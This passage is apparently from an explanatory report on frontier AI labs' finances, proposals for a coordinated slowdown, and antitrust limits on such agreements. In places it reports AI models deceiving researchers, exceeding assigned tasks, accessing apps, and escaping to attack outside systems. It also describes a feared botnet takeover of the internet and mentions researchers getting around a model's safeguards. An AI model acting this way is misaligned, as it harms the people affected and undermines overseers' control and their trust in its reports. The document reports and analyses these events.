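The commitments could push L below zero if the company couldn't resell the compute it no longer needed. At the moment it probably could, if its contracts allow it, because Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year deals. But the most eager buyers would be rival labs, so a company that stopped alone for safety might speed up the others. If several labs stopped together, or demand for AI fell, the spare compute would be worth much less.

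Some compute contracts are easy to leave. According to inter.capital, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left, it would owe $3.75 billion for the notice period instead of up to $45 billion over the full term. SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, could also end the contract and take back part of Anthropic's compute within three months.

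Payments that a company must make even if it leaves also prolong a war of attrition, because leaving saves less. In the earlier example with L at $60 billion, if half of the $10 billion yearly cost were due whether or not the company left, the average wait for the first exit would double from two years to four.

Debt makes exit worse for shareholders because lenders have the first claim on whatever is left. Holders of convertible notes would want repayment rather than shares if the share price collapsed before they converted.

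Employees have a stake in the share price too. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their holdings still depended on the later share price. Stopping alone would make those shares less valuable and leave researchers without frontier models to build, while rivals could offer them new shares and new models. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, lists the loss of key staff and reliance on a few large customers among the risks in the company's prospectus.

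### Which of these costs a pause would share

A six-month pause would not bankrupt Anthropic. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Even if it earned nothing for a year, it could meet the $70 billion in fixed commitments and have about $158 billion left for wages and other costs.

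A pause could save Anthropic money at first, because it could stop renewing the short-term compute contracts that it blames for its operating loss. But it plans to replace that compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so a larger share of its costs will continue through any pause. Pausing will probably save less in later years than it would now.

OpenAI is less able to stop alone. 商傳媒's *OpenAI 單季營收衝上百億美元 營業虧損擴大至 109 億* (2026) reports that the company recently raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and put off its stock-market listing until 2027. That roughly equals one quarter's adjusted operating loss, although an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. OpenAI will therefore need investors' confidence again soon, and a pause just before the listing could damage that confidence.

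What else a company loses by pausing depends on how long the pause lasts and whether people believe it will end. Customers can wait a few weeks for a better model, but they may switch if a rival releases two in the meantime. Researchers can work on safety for six months without giving up their careers. Investors might accept a short delay but reconsider their investment if they suspected the pause was permanent.

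Anthropic decided that it would lose too much by stopping alone. Its safety policy used to include a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that the company removed that promise on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But when Anthropic filed to go public in June, it said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, according to R&D World. The two positions are consistent if the main harm to a company from pausing is losing ground to rivals, since a joint pause would prevent most of that loss.

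### When the government switched off Anthropic's best models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared an underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards and went on general sale, while only selected partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

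Fortune (2026) reported that customers could still use the company's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. The government restored Mythos access for a group of American organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

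The withdrawal did no visible damage to revenue. Around the start of June, Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Revenue came to $11.6 billion and operating profit to $974 million, even though its best models were unavailable for more than half of June.

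But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. The quarter's revenue came almost entirely from older models, which the order didn't cover. To know what the withdrawal cost, we would need to know how much Fable would have earned in those weeks, and we can't work that out from the accounts.

Growth did slow afterward, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The withdrawal doesn't explain this well, because Fable was available for all but a few hours of the third quarter. It also gets harder for a company to keep more than doubling as it grows, and price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue, meaning a year's revenue at the current pace, rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. During the withdrawal, the analyst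 David Linthicum suggested in Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might leave. Some may have left, but total sales still rose quickly.

The ban changed forecasts mainly for the worst cases. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) kept its central estimate of annualized revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but cut the chance that Anthropic would go public by then from 88% to 78%. The low end of its range for Anthropic's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when the ban ended. Part of the remaining gap reflects the possibility that the government could impose another ban.

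Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judged that Anthropic had returned to its previous ranking. Linthicum thought the government's order might also make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model, which would have protected Anthropic's place. A company that paused voluntarily could not count on its rivals fearing a similar order.

The order differed from a pause mainly in that it stopped Anthropic from selling two models but not from developing the next ones. Its researchers fell behind very little, so the experience provides almost no evidence of how much a company would lose by going six months without training.

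### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). In tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected a major improvement on tasks done without human help.

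When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost an upgrade they had never used, and they had just received others. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in mid-November. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Nobody can say whether GPT-6.1 would have put OpenAI first in October, or for how long.

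The decision came two days before the third quarter ended, so its cost can't be measured from that quarter's results. Later results may not help much either. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The effect of a delayed upgrade would be hard to detect among changes that large.

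The case shows that a leading company will give up a release for safety and can still raise money soon afterward. But business customers wouldn't want a model that deceives its users, so holding it back also made commercial sense. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the company's safety researchers distrusted.

### Does the attrition model fit?

Anthropic fits the attrition model badly. It roughly breaks even while paying for its next models, so, like the profitable cinemas, it has no losses that would end if a rival quit.

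OpenAI fits the war-of-attrition model better, but growth might make it profitable before any rival drops out. Its revenue rose by 49% between the second and third quarters, while its adjusted costs rose by 24%. If both rates continued, revenue would catch up with costs in about a year, even if every rival survived. In the second quarter, though, revenue had grown by only 18%. At that rate, with costs still growing by 24%, OpenAI would never break even without cheaper development or fewer competitors.

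Investors' valuations don't settle whether several companies will survive. Valuations of $2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.25 trillion for OpenAI could mean that investors expect both to prosper, or equally that they expect one winner worth $3.25 trillion and give Anthropic a 62% chance of winning. Price cuts are a sign of a fight, and Bloomberg's reporting, which Dina cites, attributes part of OpenAI's recent growth to aggressive price cuts. But price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic $600 million, less than 4% of its quarterly revenue.

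The attrition model would fit much better if growth slowed. If Anthropic's commitments fell due evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, which is more than it currently earns. It has to keep growing to pay for the compute it has already ordered. A joint slowdown that also held back sales could therefore leave some companies unable to afford a contest that most can afford now, and a company running out of money would have more reason to break the agreement. This is less likely if customers would buy much more of the existing models. Anthropic's second quarter, when revenue more than doubled almost entirely without Fable, suggests that they might for a while.

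## The attempt at a joint slowdown in 2026

During 2026 the leaders of several frontier companies called for a joint slowdown, in which each company would lose much less than it would by stopping alone. Two of them promised specific steps. The companies' conduct up to early December is a first test of those calls.

### From Davos to the July statement

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei made the year's first call for a joint pause in Davos in January, but it was hypothetical. The pause they favored would have had to include Chinese developers, so neither was offering to act soon.

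By June the companies were discussing AI that designs its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each new model speeds up the research behind the next, generations arrive closer together and safety researchers have less time to study each one. The Anthropic Institute published an essay on this prospect in the same month that Anthropic called for the option of a pause. OpenAI held that governments should decide. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), its blueprint for a federal framework, the company acknowledged early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems.

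Leaving the decision to governments could mean a long wait. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by 1,171 employees, asks the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down, only for the means to do so later if that proves necessary. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, who all help decide how fast their companies move.

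John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge matters in a coordination game, and a public list of senior people at rival companies is some evidence that the others might stop. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

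### Amodei's plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. He argues for slowing down because AI progress has sped up since the summer and because OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

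He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers could learn a lot by studying them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety work.

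The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Huamani and Chan report that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could shorten the detection lag on which a later agreement would depend, though they don't slow anything down by themselves.

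In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei doesn't give a number for these limits. He expects some forms of coordination to need government support because of legal obstacles.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest to reach. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side with its deterrent.

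A joint slowdown would preserve the leading country's advantage if both sides complied. Suppose the United States is three generations of models ahead of China, and each generation takes a month. If both countries agree to take two months and do so, the United States stays three generations ahead, and researchers have twice as long to study each one. But if China secretly kept to one month while the United States took two, it would catch up in six months.

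The second step can gain only limited time without the third. As Berkowitz reports, Amodei acknowledges that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese ones. If that lead were six months, the second step alone could provide at most six of the 12 to 24 months he hopes for. He also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports, which might lengthen the lead.

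### Who promised what on September 12

Three rival leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours.

| Leader | Response to the plan | Concrete act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Admit embedded evaluators immediately |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | Not sell shares to the public in 2026 and, within days, a promise to admit evaluators too |
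| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |

Musk's support surprised people in the industry because he had not joined its earlier calls for a slowdown. Meta, which also builds frontier models, was not among the four.

None of the promised acts was a slowdown. Altman had announced the delay to OpenAI's share sale in an interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so it can't have been a response to the essay. He argued that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Staying private frees a company from the stock market's quarterly pressure, but private investors also expect growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors by the end of the month.

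Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. This makes it harder for the company to blame the law if it fails to act on its own. But a company that can improve its own safety without an exemption may still be unsure whether it can legally agree with a competitor on the pace of development.

The leaders also had a political motive. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and the midterm elections were 51 days away. The leaders may have been sincere, but a company that wanted only to avoid strict legislation would also have endorsed Amodei's plan, since agreeing in principle required no sacrifice.

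### Trump, Sacks and the White House accord

President Trump rejected the idea within days. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He then insisted that he was not downplaying the risk.

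*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes Trump's refusal to his belief that AI leadership is central to the rivalry with China and that light regulation protects that leadership. In the earlier payoff tables, this corresponds to a large prize and a small danger, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei sees a bigger danger, so he and Trump could disagree about slowing down even if they agreed on every fact about China.

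David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, but he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

The dare is a reasonable but inconclusive test of sincerity. A company that wants a joint slowdown may still race if it expects the others to. But that excuse is weaker once the leaders of four rival labs have publicly said they want one. One of them could have announced a specific limit that it would keep for three months and extend if the others matched it. Irving's defense of a reversible pause would apply here too, since the company could lift its limit if the others didn't follow.

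Congress did not act either. Some legislators begged House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep it in session to deal with AI, but Garekar describes Congress as divided and inactive on the subject and considers major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

Instead, Trump got the companies to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, and published it on his social network. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The accord's title therefore doesn't imply an agreement about machines that surpass people. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia.

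Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, including whether they break into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
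- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could discuss the pace of development at these meetings, but the accord doesn't require it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. A company that ignored the accord would risk its reputation and perhaps provoke legislation, since the text leaves open the possibility that the measures might become law.

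Even full compliance wouldn't slow a company down much. An auditor could find that all of a company's controls were working while the company trained new models as fast as its chips allowed. The outside auditor is also weaker than Amodei's embedded evaluators, who would watch training every day and report incidents. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks, who 17 days earlier had challenged the companies to slow down, praised them for "accepting responsibility", although they had not agreed to slow down.

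The government may have more influence through a separate arrangement. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", roughly those at least as capable as the best models available. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration declined to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it gives officials any say over the pace of development.

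### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic kept its one immediate promise. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay also sketches legislation with five elements. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) would make development more open to outsiders. The other two, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a broader requirement to pace the frontier, would restrict speed directly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps toward following the framework voluntarily and hopes to formalize them over time.

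OpenAI also kept its promise to stay private in 2026. But on the day of the accord, it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech at the launch, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The warnings preceded the September pledges, so dismissing them doesn't show that OpenAI broke its word, but it is a reason outsiders might want evaluators who can report their findings directly.

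Both companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 58 days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The releases don't violate the pledge, because Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast". A release is consistent with pacing if the safety work was finished first.

The best evidence for a slowdown is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, after which customers got their next upgrade about two to six weeks late. This estimate is uncertain, because OpenAI may have always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. Even if releases slowed, development may not have, because researchers can work on the next model while an earlier one waits for approval.

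Spending doesn't indicate a slowdown either. Anthropic needs growing revenue to meet its $895 billion in commitments, and better models are its main way of getting that revenue. The commitments don't prove that Anthropic is racing, though, because a company can also use computing power to serve customers or study safety.

By early December no public agreement limited how fast the companies could improve their models, and nobody could show a measurable slowdown. That would require knowing how fast each company would have gone otherwise. Suppose a lab could have built four generations of models in a year but held itself to three. If it had built two the year before, outsiders would see it speeding up even though it had held back. Conversely, a lab that built three because it couldn't manage a fourth could claim that it had chosen to hold back.

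Twelve weeks is also a short time to change a company's plans, and the models released in November must have been in development before September. A real slowdown that began in September might not show until the next generation of models. Musk and Hassabis are even harder to assess because they named no action that anyone could check.

### China and the Manchester Compact

Xi Jinping visited Washington less than two weeks after Amodei's essay appeared. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel between their countries. Amodei, citing the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), describes the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents and a step toward further cooperation.

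A hotline could prevent some misunderstandings. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, American officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. The hotline might also help a later agreement, because governments that exchange reports of accidents learn whether to trust each other's accounts. But it doesn't commit either country to slow down or require either government to reveal how capable its companies' unreleased models are.

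Chinese companies did not join the September calls. Berkowitz noted at the time that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. This is the biggest gap in Amodei's plan, since the speed limit he most wants from China is also the agreement he considers hardest to reach. He argues that moving from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. A government that thought it was about to overtake its rival might disagree, because slowing down would delay it from taking the lead.

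Britain made a broader proposal on November 30. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

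The compact could bring American and Chinese leaders into the same negotiation, but none of its four announced subjects is a limit on speed. Disclosure and independent checks would make such a limit easier to add later. However, G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, and Amodei has warned of a takeover of the internet between March and September 2027. Even if he is wrong by several months, the compact might come after the danger it is meant to prevent.

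Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the October launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands that governments reach an international agreement to slow AI down. Governments could bind companies that would rather not take part.

### Why the companies don't simply stop

Critics ask why people who fear AI keep building it. Amodei answered in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that it is possible to build it safely.

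Only the first of these reasons depends on what rivals do. If every country stopped, no authoritarian state would build AI first, but people would still lose the benefits, and Amodei would still believe that careful companies could provide them safely. This is in tension with the support he expressed in Davos for a joint pause. He may have decided since then that slow progress is better than none, or think a universal pause too unlikely to be worth discussing. Either way, rivals can no longer assume that Anthropic would join a complete stop if they offered one.

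Amodei also defends staying at the frontier as part of what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic shows that a safety practice is possible and tells recruits to mention it to the companies they turned down, which pushes those companies to copy it. He thinks this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

Amodei's race-to-the-top argument is plausible for practices that put a company at little commercial disadvantage. Within days of Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised to do the same, which is the sort of imitation Amodei describes. But a rival has no commercial reason to copy a slower pace, since it could win customers by moving faster. The race to the top may therefore spread audits and tests without slowing development.

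In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether companies should set the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. The company was also preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion a year. Karpf argues that the public shouldn't entrust Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is genuine.

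The objection has some force because Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would suit the leader best. But Altman and Musk had reason to oppose a plan that froze them behind Anthropic, and both supported it. Perhaps they expected to catch up during a slowdown, or worried more about the danger than about their ranking. All three might also gain if costly safety rules kept new competitors out. A government could reduce suspicion of the companies' motives by setting the limits itself, but the American government has refused.

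A company that stopped alone would also accomplish less than critics sometimes suppose. With Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, Anthropic could have delayed the frontier only until OpenAI caught up. That might be worth doing if OpenAI then stopped too, but much less so if it carried on. This is not a reason to refuse even a small slowdown. A delay of a few weeks would hurt a company far less than leaving the frontier, and it would show rivals that the company meant what it had said.

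Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike the promise to pause that the company dropped in February, this statement gives no test for when to stop. Rivals and the public would therefore have to rely on the judgment of people whose company would lose most of its value by stopping.

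## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

A company that will stop only if its rivals stop too must reach an understanding with them, and American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts read as agreements that unreasonably reduce competition. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute companies that make such agreements, and customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss.

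### What the law forbids

An agreement doesn't have to be written. Courts look for a shared commitment to a common plan, and they can infer one from statements and meetings followed by similar conduct. But copying a rival isn't an agreement, so two gas stations can lawfully match each other's prices. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each might have done so for its own reasons.

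Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. In the June Lawfare analysis *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes agreements to limit output as the typical restraint that antitrust law exists to prevent. Four bakers who agree to bake a fifth fewer loaves will push up the price of bread without discussing prices.

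An agreement to innovate slowly can harm customers too, because they pay the same for a worse product. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four leading American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Safety is a weak defense for an agreement that limits competition. In 1978 a national society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead reads the act as Congress's decision that competition produces better results, which leaves judges little room to find that an industry is too dangerous for competition.

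Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

The Supreme Court's 1984 decision on televised college football is slightly more favorable to AI companies. The court said that it ordinarily condemns limits on output outright, but because college teams must agree on some rules to have a league at all, it weighed the effects of this limit before striking it down. AI companies would find it hard to claim the same treatment, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

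### Slowing separately, sharing standards and pausing together

If each company decides for itself to slow down, Section 1 doesn't apply, even if all of them slow down at about the same time. The legal risk comes from how they announce it. According to Felstead, Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a statement is useful in a coordination game because it assures rivals that they wouldn't be stopping alone, but to a plaintiff's lawyer it looks like an offer to make an agreement. A company could more safely announce that it will train nothing above 10^26 operations until March, whatever anyone else does, but then it has no protection if nobody follows.

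Courts usually judge shared safety standards under the rule of reason. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, an earlier paper by Felstead, lists several kinds of cooperation that don't directly limit anyone's output, such as testing each other's models and sharing accident reports. But companies can misuse a standard to exclude competitors. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to add plastic conduit to the association's code. The court refused to shield the largest manufacturer from liability.

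A rule that every model must pass a certain test before release would probably be lawful if the test were no stricter than safety required and newcomers could pass it, but a rule that each company may release only one model a year would be a limit on output, even if the companies called it a safety standard.

The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the president's approval may not protect them from antitrust liability. When oil companies argued in 1940 that federal officials had known about their scheme to support gasoline prices, the Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity.

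An explicit joint pause carries the most legal risk. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. A formal agreement to do this could count as a plain limit on output, which a court would condemn outright. The companies would be somewhat safer legally if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work, much as it would under a direct agreement.

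Commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties would make a pause hold, but they would also be the best evidence against it in court, because they help to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding is harder to prove, but the companies would also find it harder to tell whether anyone had broken it.

Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against a joint pause even if the companies solved the verification problem. A company that would eventually win in court could still spend years defending itself against customers and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

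### The subscribers who sued

The first such case came six days after Amodei's September essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). They want to represent all paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would make those subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

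The complaint relies on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman then said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Stan reports that the complaint cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

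The plaintiffs object to the companies coordinating privately without regulation or an exemption from Congress. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for either, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want triple damages, a jury trial and a court order against the alleged conduct. Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that no court had certified the class by October 3.

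The case has weaknesses. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction but didn't commit to any specific action, so their statements are weak evidence of a common plan. Lehane's remark is better evidence of contact, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. The plaintiffs must also show that they have been harmed or soon will be, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing stronger models. A real slowdown would give them a much stronger case, especially if the companies had put its terms in writing.

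Losing an antitrust suit might not ruin an AI company. If 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth $1 a month less to each of them, they lose $600 million over a year, and triple damages come to $1.8 billion. OpenAI lost about six times that amount in a single quarter, on its adjusted figures. But claims by business customers could be far larger, and a court can make any one defendant pay the entire sum.

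### The request for an exemption

Amodei had asked only for permission to hold certain conversations. OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown might break the law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies made a much broader request, asking Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would cover the slowdown itself. In calling this "moat-digging," the administration accused the companies of using safety to protect their position from competitors.

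According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions. The two requests are compatible, since a company could want an exemption to cover the years before Congress passes any rules. Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

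Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on whom it binds. If only the four leaders slow down, newcomers can catch up, so the leaders weaken their own position. If the rules also hold back newcomers, or require audits that only rich companies can afford, the leaders keep their customers and spend less on development. But an agreement that leaves newcomers free to overtake its members is unlikely to last. The leaders therefore have a legitimate reason to want newcomers included, though a company that only wanted to block competition would ask for the same thing. A government could separate the legitimate aim from the anticompetitive one by writing the rules itself and paying for small companies' audits.

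Some lawyers think the companies already have enough legal freedom to coordinate on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. One little-used route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. But using it would require cooperation from an administration that opposes a slowdown.

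In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' anonymous views on whether a safety slowdown needs special protection (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that if agencies excused harm to competition for the sake of safety, they would soon face requests to excuse it for other social goals.

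Anthropic asked for such guidance as early as 2024, the year the Justice Department and FTC's old guidelines on cooperation between competitors lapsed. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new ones. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) suggests that companies shouldn't expect much leniency. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be an AI giant but also to be sure that companies weren't breaking the law by sharing information and collaborating.

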